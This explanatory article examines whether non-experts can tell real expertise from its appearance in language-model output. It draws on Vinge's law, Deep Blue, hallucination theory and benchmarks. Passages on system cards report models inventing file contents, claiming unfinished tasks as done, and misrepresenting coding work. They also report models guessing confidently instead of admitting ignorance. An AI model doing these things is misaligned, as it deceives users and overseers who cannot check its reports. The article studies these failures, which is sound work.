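# Can language models do expert-level work reliably, and can a non-expert tell? The "smart villain" problem

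## What the "smart villain" problem is

The smart villain problem is the difficulty of telling real competence from the appearance of competence when the judge lacks the expertise the work is supposed to show. The name comes from storytelling, where an author who wants a brilliant villain has to portray someone cleverer than the author, for an audience that sees only the signs of cleverness.

People who read what language models write are now in a similar position. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, and its developers usually train it further on ratings from people or automatic scorers. Language models write diagnoses, proofs and literature reviews like those that specialists with doctorates produce, often for people who could not have written them. Some of this work is expert-level, meaning that specialists in the field who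 judged it closely would accept it from a qualified colleague, but some only appears to be.

(The phrase "smart villain" is not an established technical term in AI evaluation. It belongs to novelists and to people who run role-playing games, who have had the problem for much longer.)

### The story Vinge could not write

In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a computer scientist and science fiction writer, was in his last year of high school and wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. He described the plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote that part, and he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he planned to get famous with it and then write the important story, the one with a human hero.

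He never did. He once tried something similar, and John W. Campbell, the editor who had bought the chimpanzee story for the magazine *Analog*, turned it down in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reprints Vinge's account. Vinge concluded that writers should keep their superhumans offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or after they have become senile. In a 2003 interview, Blaschke's *Vernor Vinge*, he added that a writer can have a disaster knock civilization back to a level readers can follow, or invent a limit on how far technology can progress, as he did in his own space operas.

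All of these avoid showing the mind in question. It was possible to write the chimpanzee because he knows more than we do but doesn't think better, so any reader can follow him. He has access to billions of facts, but when he needs a pass code in a hurry, he gets a paragraph of a cryptography report instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, later reworded the lesson as Vinge's law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, you would have to be that smart yourself. Speed is a partial exception. A fast mind is easier to depict than a deep one because, as the science fiction writer Larry Niven has observed, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

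A game-master, who runs a tabletop role-playing game and speaks for its villains, faces this problem during play. A column on Gnome Stew, a blog for game-masters, says it is a common problem to have to play a villain more intelligent than any human, such as a dragon or a mad AI. The column recommends giving the villain the smartest possible defences whose drawbacks the villain would accept. For example, an undead sorcerer posing as a goodly lord could fill his castle moat with burning filth and skeletal sea serpents, but his subjects would think less of him. The advice is sensible, but Vinge's law still applies, because the villain's defences can only be as smart as the ones the game-master can think of.

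### How authors get round the law

Authors do cheat, within limits, and Yudkowsky described three ways to do so in a series of posts on writing intelligent characters. *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (katydee, 2014) recommended the series to readers of the forum LessWrong.

An author can plant the solution in advance. The character seems to improvise an escape from whatever is nearby, but the author put it there three chapters earlier. Edgar Allan Poe, whose detective Dupin is an ancestor of most fictional geniuses, described this in a letter of August 1846, *Edgar Allan Poe to Phillip P. Cooke*. He wrote that it takes no great ingenuity to unravel a web that you wove yourself for that purpose. Readers confuse Dupin's ingenuity with the writer's, he said, and think the tales are cleverer than they are "on account of their method and air of method".

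An author can also choose only puzzles that the character can solve, so the character appears able to handle whatever comes up. A seller can do the same by demonstrating a product only on problems it can solve. Unless observers are told, they can't know whether the seller or the buyer picked the problems.

A novelist can also make a plan that seems good succeed just by writing that it does. In real life, plans that seem great often fail.

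This last device matters most for language models because real work lacks it. A heist in a thriller succeeds because the novelist says it does, and no reader can show otherwise. Whether a treatment plan works depends on facts such as whether the drug interacts with the patient's other medicines, however well the plan is written. But someone who reads the plan before it is carried out is in the same position as a thriller reader before the heist, and can only see that the plan seems good.

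The judge is whoever decides how good a piece of work is, whether a specialist, a layperson or another language model. Apparent quality is how good the work looks to a given judge. Actual quality is how good it is, as careful expert checking or events in the world would show. Only apparent quality depends on the judge. The simplest case in which the two differ is the hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a reference to a paper that does not exist can have a plausible title, authors and year, and look exactly like a real one on the page.

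Human work fails in the same way. In Mad Genius Club's *The Unwritten Genius* (2012), the novelist Sarah Hoyt recalls a short story of hers that *Analog* had accepted and printed. Her older son later read it and asked why the character didn't do one simple thing at the beginning, which would have made the rest of the story unnecessary, and Hoyt had no answer. She had been concentrating on a technological problem, and so had the editors, since such problems are what *Analog* is about. The editors were no less able than her son, but they missed an everyday habit of people younger than themselves. To find a fault, a judge needs knowledge of the part of the work where it occurs.

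### What the audience can see

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a test for fictional villains in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book about superintelligence. If much of the audience can see a better plan than the villain's, a truly dangerous villain would have seen it too. Their example of a villain who fails this test is Ultron, the supposedly brilliant AI of a 2015 superhero film. Ultron tries to wipe out humanity by attaching rockets to a city, lifting it and dropping it like a meteor, with robot guards that the heroes can defeat by punching them. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether Ultron had more effective methods available, and it produced a long list that included an engineered virus.

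The test is a good one, but it can only rule genius out, which it does when the audience can see a better plan. If the audience can't see one, the villain may be a genius, or the plan may have a flaw that only a structural engineer would notice. Passing the test means that any faults lie outside what this audience knows.

Yudkowsky and Soares call Alice *efficient relative to Bob* in some domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which Alice goes wrong. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to nearly everyone, though not relative to the chess program Stockfish. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible amateur looks at the board again before deciding it is a mistake. Somebody only moderately better than you deserves less deference, because you will sometimes correctly spot their blunders.

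This is reasonable for Carlsen, whose results anyone can look up. It becomes a problem when a reader gives a stranger the same respect because the stranger's moves look deep. The reader then treats "I can't find anything wrong with it" both as a reason to think the author is an expert and as a reason to distrust their own doubts.

Work far above the audience's level doesn't reliably look good either. As a young writer, Hoyt thought that characters would seem smart if they did things clearly beyond normal human thinking, but they seemed baffling and more than a little crazy. She recommends showing the character's reasoning on the page and, if necessary, letting the other characters be impressed. Both techniques can convince readers that a character is smart, but they would work about as well if the character's reasoning were wrong in a way readers wouldn't catch.

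*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives an example from outside fiction. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand why running cold river water over nearby surfaces might work. A sketch of an air conditioner would not make sense to them without an explanation or a demonstration, because they lack the facts that make it a good idea. As Yudkowsky put it in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, it's hard to distinguish the grades above your own. The eleventh-century householder couldn't tell a drawing of a working design from impressive-looking nonsense, but they could judge a running machine by feeling whether the room was cool.

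### Making and judging

Vinge's law can suggest two different worries about language models, which are easy to confuse. The first is that a model may be unable to do better than the people who wrote most of the text it learns from, just as a character can't outthink an author. The second is that an audience that knows less may be unable to tell brilliance from the signs of it.

The worry about making expert-level work has not held up well. An early counterexample came in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. It had calibrated itself on hundreds of thousands of games by the best human players, and grandmasters had advised its programmers. But it could also evaluate 200 million positions a second, which those players could not, so it was never just an average of its sources. Language models now provide counterexamples too. In 2026 a 23-year-old amateur named Liam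 Price used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem, number 1196 in the collection named after Paul Erdős. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* reports that the main logical breakthrough came from the model and that world-class mathematicians then verified it.

A fictional character can't be much cleverer than the author, because the author does all of the character's thinking. The analogy fails for language models because the person asking the question doesn't work out the answer. Their ability therefore doesn't limit how good the answer can be. It may be far beyond anything they could produce, but it may also be wrong in ways they could never detect.

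If anything, that makes the judge's position worse than the reader's. A sceptical reader of a thriller can use Vinge's law to guess that the mastermind is about as clever as the novelist, but nobody can make that guess about a proof from a language model. In Price's case, an amateur was able to obtain the solution, and leading mathematicians confirmed that it was correct.

Existing evidence largely answers whether language models can produce expert-level work, but whether a non-expert can judge that work remains an open question however good the models get. From here on, "the smart villain problem" refers to this second question.

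### What a weaker judge can still know

The judge can still predict some things about a stronger player. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a weaker player can't predict them, and neither could the people who wrote the program, but they could all predict with some confidence that it would win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a player's next move and more sure of the final result as the player gets stronger.

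People every day predict outcomes without being able to predict the steps that lead to them. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you are quite sure you will arrive at the airport because you know that your friend wants to get you there and knows the way.

How much can the judge learn from the moves alone? A thought experiment on Arbital gives a rather discouraging answer. Suppose that in each position you write down, for every legal move, the probability that Deep Blue will play it. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its move by lottery from exactly the probabilities you wrote down. On any given turn you expect the same things from both players. Yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you, and you would fancy your chances against RandomBlue. (You can hold both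 beliefs only because you can't calculate your way through all the possible games. With unlimited computing power you would have to reconcile them.)

A surprising move therefore means opposite things in the two cases. Deep Blue plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. If you expected *x* and it plays *z*, it rated *z* above *x* and every other move on the board. You may have overrated *x*, but because *z* had to beat all the other moves too, you most likely underrated *z* and are in more trouble than you knew. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has picked at random a move that you rightly thought poor, and your chances are better than you expected. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* made much the same point, that an opponent who moves at random also surprises you often, and each surprise makes you more confident of winning.

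Suppose you don't know which of the two you are facing. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising odds on new evidence, you multiply your odds by the probability of what you saw if the player is Deep Blue, divided by its probability if the player is RandomBlue. For any single move that ratio is exactly 1, because RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your own probabilities for Deep Blue. Seeing the move should therefore not change your odds, however strange or beautiful it looks. The result of a game should change them. If you give Deep Blue a 95% chance of beating you and RandomBlue a 5% chance (made-up figures), one defeat should multiply your odds that it is Deep Blue by 19.

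RandomBlue is an extreme case. Real judges usually know something about the subject, which helps them judge. In another Arbital example, people who found a giant alien machine could infer from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that somebody very capable had built it, even without knowing what it was for, because they already understood pipes and cables. In a small enough domain the problem disappears, since anybody who has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly can check every move of any opponent.

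A layperson with a single impressive report from a language model is mostly in the position of the observer who sees a single chess move. Chess skill is also unusually easy for non-experts to judge, because both players want to win, everyone agrees on what winning is, and the result arrives within hours. A literature review has no such decisive result, and the harm from a bad one may take years to show up and may never be traced back to the review.

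Even a world chess champion can badly misjudge an opponent's ability from its moves. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat the chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, and won the first game of the rematch in May 1997. Near the end of that game, the computer made a move that looked crazy by all human standards. According to Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* (2015), Kasparov studied the move that evening with his own chess computer and concluded that Deep Blue had been trying to lure him into a long losing sequence. He took the apparent blunder as a sign of how far ahead the machine could calculate.

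In the second game, Kasparov made something like the opposite mistake. After Deep Blue played a move he called "human-like", he came to believe that a grandmaster was secretly controlling the machine. IBM denied it. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* traces the move to an idea about open files that the programmers had learned from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and written into the code before the match. Kasparov lost that game, drew the next three and lost the last, for a final score of 3.5–2.5. Whether the strange move in the first game had shaken him is disputed, but there is less dispute about what the move meant. One of the designers later explained that a glitch had stopped the program from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random.

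## How language models come to write convincing errors

A language model's false statements resemble its true ones in form and tone because the same process produces both. Developers train a model in two stages, and it then writes its answers one small piece at a time. Convincing errors can arise at each of these steps.

### Learning to predict text

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a confident error brings a large penalty. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

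This procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false, but it teaches form very well. A large collection of text contains a huge number of sentences that give someone's date of birth. The model learns how to write such a sentence from all of them, but it can learn a particular person's birthday only from the few sentences about that person. It therefore masters the form long before it has all the facts, and the same is true of the layout of a reference or the phrasing of a clinical guideline. Writers also tend to leave out what they don't know, so the training text contains many confidently stated dates of birth and few admissions that a date is unknown to the writer.

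In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and got three different wrong titles. One chatbot gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

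### Why true training text still produces errors

Models repeat some of the many falsehoods in their training text. But Kalai and his co-authors, a team of three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech, prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if all of that text were true. Their proof links writing valid text to sorting things into two classes, a task that statisticians understand much better.

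Suppose someone shows you statements one at a time and asks which are valid. Half are true statements from the training text, and half come at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can take this test, because it already gives every statement a probability. If there are *E* plausible false statements, count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. The misclassification rate is how often this verdict is wrong, and it sets a floor under the model's errors when it writes:

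error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with *E*, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

If the test passes a tenth of all the false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/*E*, so it must write false statements at least a tenth of the time. If the test rejects some true statements, a share of the training text lies below the threshold, and so does about the same share of a calibrated model's output. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most *V*/*E* of all the output, since there are only *V* valid statements and each of these has a probability of at most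 1/*E*. The rest of the output below the threshold is false. Adding the two amounts of false output gives the formula, which has a 2 in it because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The test therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. The formula then puts the model's error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73%.

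The formula is useful only if *δ* is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of everything above the threshold up or down would lower the training penalty, and a training procedure that works should have already made such an easy improvement. They reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training.

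Kalai and his co-authors argue, correctly, that hallucination isn't inevitable, contrary to what several earlier writers had argued. A program that answered questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be calibrated in their sense. It would also be of little use to someone who wants a literature review. The same paper cites theoretical work on this trade-off, which found that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

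### Facts that appear only once

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The facts a model has seen only once indicate how many it has never seen, so they matter even if the model has memorised them. Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is about a fifth.

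Under the exact theorem, with *N* training examples, there is at least a 99% probability that the error rate is no lower than the once-seen share minus 2/*E*, minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, minus *δ*. For birthdays with a once-seen share of 20%, ignoring *δ*, this gives a floor of 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly the once-seen share, so the floor is close to the highest possible.

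The theorem assumes that each fact is independent of the others and can be written in only one way, that the training text is free of errors, and that people ask about the same things the text covers. Kalai and his co-authors point out that relaxing some of these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. Relaxing independence could lower it, because many claims in expert work follow a pattern. A chemist can often predict how a compound will behave from its structure, and a model may be right about it without having seen the sentence. The number of patients in a trial, the page on which a judgment begins and the year of a paper are much more like birthdays, which follow no pattern. An expert report mixes both kinds of claim. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many texts give it, but the birthday-like facts in an expert report are often ones that few texts contain.

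Some errors have other causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3, when there is only one. The information is in the question, but the model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Models can also make errors on questions unlike anything in their training text, and some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, are too hard for any computer.

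### Ratings and exam marks

Next comes post-training, the further training on ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This removes a good many errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It also gives nearly everything the model writes the same helpful and assured tone, including the errors that remain. (Ratings from people who can't check an answer can also raise approval without raising correctness.)

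*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that post-training doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" because the field grades them like students in an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then scores better on average than a blank. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Nine of them mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

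Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average. Multiply by 1 − *t* and this is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points. (At *t* = 0.75 it costs 3, although the paper prints 2.)

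The effect on rankings can be large. Imagine two models taking a test of 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 50% chance on the other 40. One model always answers, and the other says "I don't know" to the 40 it is unsure of. These are their average scores:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Always answers | Says "I don't know" to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77 | 57 |
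| 0.5 | 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 30 |

Under ordinary marking, the guesser scores 20 points more than the other model, although it gives 23 wrong answers and the other gives 3. The rule also penalizes overconfidence. A model that assigns 95% confidence to its answers but is right only 70% of the time will answer at the 0.9 threshold and lose an average of 2 points per question.

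Human exams have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The new part of the proposal is to print the threshold in the question and apply it to benchmarks already in wide use. Kalai and his co-authors think separate hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

This half of their argument is weaker than the half about pretraining. The proof that guessing scores better than leaving an answer blank is trivial, as they say, and counting scoring rules doesn't show how much those rules shape the models. To show that, someone would have to train the same model under rules that favor guessing and under rules that don't, then compare the results. Developers can also reward abstention in training and accept a lower place on the leaderboard. And the scheme treats all errors alike, so a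 biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly made up. They acknowledge this limit and suggest that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long texts.

### Writing the answer

A language model writes its reply token by token, usually picking each one at random according to its probabilities. Nearly all the probability is on one date for Einstein's birthday, but it is spread over many for Kalai's. The model gives a single date in both cases. The reply leaves out the probabilities, which measure the model's uncertainty, so a reader can't tell a date that had a 99% chance of being picked from one that had a 1% chance.

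Guesses also tend to be specific, and specific detail helps make a text look expert. Like a student bluffing in an exam, a model tends to write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", although the vaguer answer is far more likely to be true.

What a model has already written affects what it writes next. Once a reply has placed a dissertation at Harvard, later tokens have to fit Harvard, so an error can come with details that agree with it. Kalai and colleagues don't blame all of this on the token-by-token method. People also speak one word at a time, and the minimum error rate derived from pretraining applies to any model that fits the distribution of the text, however it produces its sentences.

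### Long reports

A short answer may contain three or four checkable claims, while a research report may contain several hundred. Suppose a report makes 300 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So about one report in twenty contains no errors, and the average report contains three. Even a report with 69 such claims is more likely than not to contain an error.

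Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance of an error-free 300-claim report to 74%. Raising that chance to 95% would require an error rate of about one in 5,800 claims.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model misreads a clinical trial, everything it takes from that trial may be wrong. Suppose the 300 claims come in 30 groups of ten, each resting on one source, and the model misreads one source in a hundred and gets all ten claims wrong. The error rate per claim is still 1% and the average is still three errors per report, but now 74% of reports have no errors and the others have at least ten each. About a quarter of reports therefore need a whole passage thrown out, whereas with independent errors nearly every report would need a few small corrections. A reader who can't check the sources can't tell the bad reports from the rest.

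Figures from OpenAI suggest some clustering. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, and AIgazine gives numbers from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with another AI model doing the grading, the three models of the time scored as follows:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
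|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would put an error in 5.8% of answers only if each answer had about seven claims. Most real answers probably have more, so either the errors cluster or many of the wrong claims were too minor to count as major errors. If the 0.8% rate also held for reports of 300 independent claims, which is far from certain, 9% of them would contain no errors.

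### Search, reasoning and saying "I don't know"

A model's hallucination rate depends on what people ask it and on whether it can look things up. Candid.Technology reports that OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, hallucinated 33% of the time in one set of OpenAI's tests. The 1.1% for GPT-5 came from different tests, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much more reliable models became.

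Search helps because a model that can find Kalai's dissertation in a library catalogue doesn't need to have memorised it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. But they note that right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when a search finds no answer, and that search doesn't stop a model from miscounting letters.

A model can also cite a real source that doesn't support its point. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, describes an exercise in which teams of specialists worked with the model on biology problems. According to extracts reproduced in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was highly capable of supporting a literature review, but it cited work "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Checking that each reference exists would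 not catch either error.

Longer reasoning doesn't always reduce errors. It fixed the letter count, which the model could work out from the question, but it can't supply a birthday the model never learned. The o3 model reasoned at length and hallucinated twice as often as its predecessor o1, at least partly because it made more claims overall, both right and wrong.

OpenAI's more recent results are better, though harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was greatest at the settings with very little reasoning, perhaps because longer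 reasoning had already removed some of Sol's errors. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to hallucination, and warns against treating the error rates as typical of ordinary use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, citing the internal hallucination benchmark as one example.

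A model can give fewer wrong answers by abstaining more often, even if it has learned nothing new. But a newer model may also abstain less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports a test of factual questions without access to sources. The new model answered "I don't know" less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error.

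A new model can have nearly the same net score as an old one even though its answers are less reliable. Suppose (with made-up figures) that out of 100 questions, the old model gets 60 right and 15 wrong and declines 25, while the new one gets 66 right and 21 wrong and declines 13. Right minus wrong is 45 for both, but the share of given answers that are right falls from 80% to 76%. If each wrong answer loses 9 points instead of one, the old model scores −75 and the new one −123. Someone collecting ideas to check later might still prefer the new model, but a person with no way to check should prefer the old one.

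The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that measures both how well a model recalls facts and how often it invents them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 40 on the benchmark's overall index, which balances the two, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for recall but only 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance. This combination can mislead non-experts, who will see the model answer familiar questions correctly and may then trust it on unfamiliar ones.

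Penalising errors is one remedy, but it changes a model's ranking only if the penalty is heavy enough. Fable 5 led an index that counts invented facts against a model, because its correct answers outweighed the penalty for its wrong guesses.

### Files that were never there

If a person asks a model to summarise an attached contract but forgets to attach it, the model should say that the contract is missing. It may instead make up clauses and summarise them, because a summary is the kind of text that usually follows such a request.

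Developers test for this directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts from April. One set asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as running code or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. The guide reports a non-hallucination rate of 84.8% for Mythos Preview, or about 15 failures in every 100 prompts. That is a high failure rate, since the model only had to say that something was missing.

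In September, Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier Claude models on a broader measure. In Anthropic's automated audit, another model plays the user in about 4,100 simulated investigations, and a model judge (a language model that grades another's work) scores the results. One score covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, the output of tools or the user's earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than its predecessors, and it also claimed less often to have finished tasks that it hadn't. The scenarios are artificial and Anthropic itself finds the absolute values hard to interpret, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models and don't show how far the rate of 15 failures in 100 has fallen.

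OpenAI ran a similar test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misrepresentation, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against such deception that its products include. These are large improvements, but a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, so a user can't tell from the ratio how often Astra still fails.

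When a file is missing, the error is also unusually easy for the user to catch. Someone who knows they attached nothing can see at once that the summary is invented, even if they know no contract law. If they had attached the contract and the model had misread one clause, they would need to read and understand the contract themselves to find the mistake.

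## How models compare with experts on controlled tests

Someone who can't tell whether a model has misread a clause can still ask how often models and lawyers misread clauses. Researchers answer such questions with controlled tests, in which models and specialists do the same work under set conditions. The tests differ mainly in who decides what counts as good work.

In an exam, the question writer sets the correct answer in advance, and marking means checking responses against it. Exams are cheap to run, and testers can give one to a new model the day it comes out, but they only work for questions with short answers that somebody already knows. In a blind comparison, a specialist picks the better of two finished pieces of work without knowing who or what made them. This works for reports and spreadsheets, but the better piece may still be bad. In a project test, evaluators judge whether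 a paying client would accept the work. This is closest to what a customer wants to know, but it is slow and expensive, and a nearly finished job gets the same mark as an empty file.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By late 2024 the best models did so well on older exams that the scores no longer distinguished between them. One of these exams was GPQA, which has science questions that most skilled non-experts can't answer even with web access. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, set out to write a harder exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they asked specialists for questions with a single short answer that a web search wouldn't quickly turn up. More than 1,000 people from 500 institutions contributed. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) quotes a question about Jason's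 maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology and describes another about the forces on a block that is attached to a rigid rod and slides along a rail.

The organisers tested each submitted question on several leading models and discarded the questions they answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts survived. Specialists then reviewed those, and 2,500 made the final exam. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the organisers then removed errors that the public had reported for a bounty and questions whose answers were easy to find online.

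OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. The organisers had discarded the questions that models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low score, and o1 would have done much better on a random sample of specialists' questions. Phan and his co-authors also asked each model how confident it was, and the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 48.4% by February 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

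Fable 5.2 had tools and o1 did not, which accounts for some of the rise, but the rise is still very large. Human specialists score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science, but the exam covers more than 100 subjects, so no single person could come near 74% on the whole exam.

### When the answer key is wrong

One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a thousandth of a second or less. Chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature and reactive, so it may not be a noble gas.

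FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, used this example in a July 2025 audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. The exam's organisers had specialists recheck the answers and found less disagreement, about 18% in biology, chemistry and health and 15% across all the public questions. FutureHouse partly blamed the review rules, which didn't require reviewers to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

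The filter made this worse because it selected for questions with wrong official answers as well as hard ones. Suppose that 3% (an invented figure) of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100 questions, had a wrong official answer. A model will seldom give the same wrong answer as the contributor, so nearly all of these would pass the filter as too hard for models. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that remained.

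A wrong key is a failure of judging, and of the same kind that the exam's users are trying to avoid. A contributor who knew more than the reviewer about some narrow subject supplied a confident answer and a plausible explanation, and the reviewer let it through. The mistake then became the standard. A model that gives the right answer to such a question loses the mark, and nobody reading the leaderboard can see that it was right. (A computer-checked proof avoids most of this, but very few questions come with one.)

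If 15% of the exam's official answers are wrong, a candidate who answers every question correctly would score about 85%, so 74.2% is closer to a perfect performance than it looks. To score 95%, a model would have to give the same wrong answers as the answer key on many questions.

The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis used it in October 2026, and IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* gives scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The questions and models differ from those behind the 74.2%, so these scores don't show a decline. A better answer key makes the scores more trustworthy, but producing it took people who knew more than the original reviewers or had more time to check.

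### Finished work, judged blind

Most professional work has no answer key. *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a benchmark, named after gross domestic product, that tests models on work that people hand to a boss or a client. Professionals with an average of 14 years in the job wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. One accounting task asks for a profit-and-loss report on a music tour. Each task comes with any files it needs and a professional's version of the finished work.

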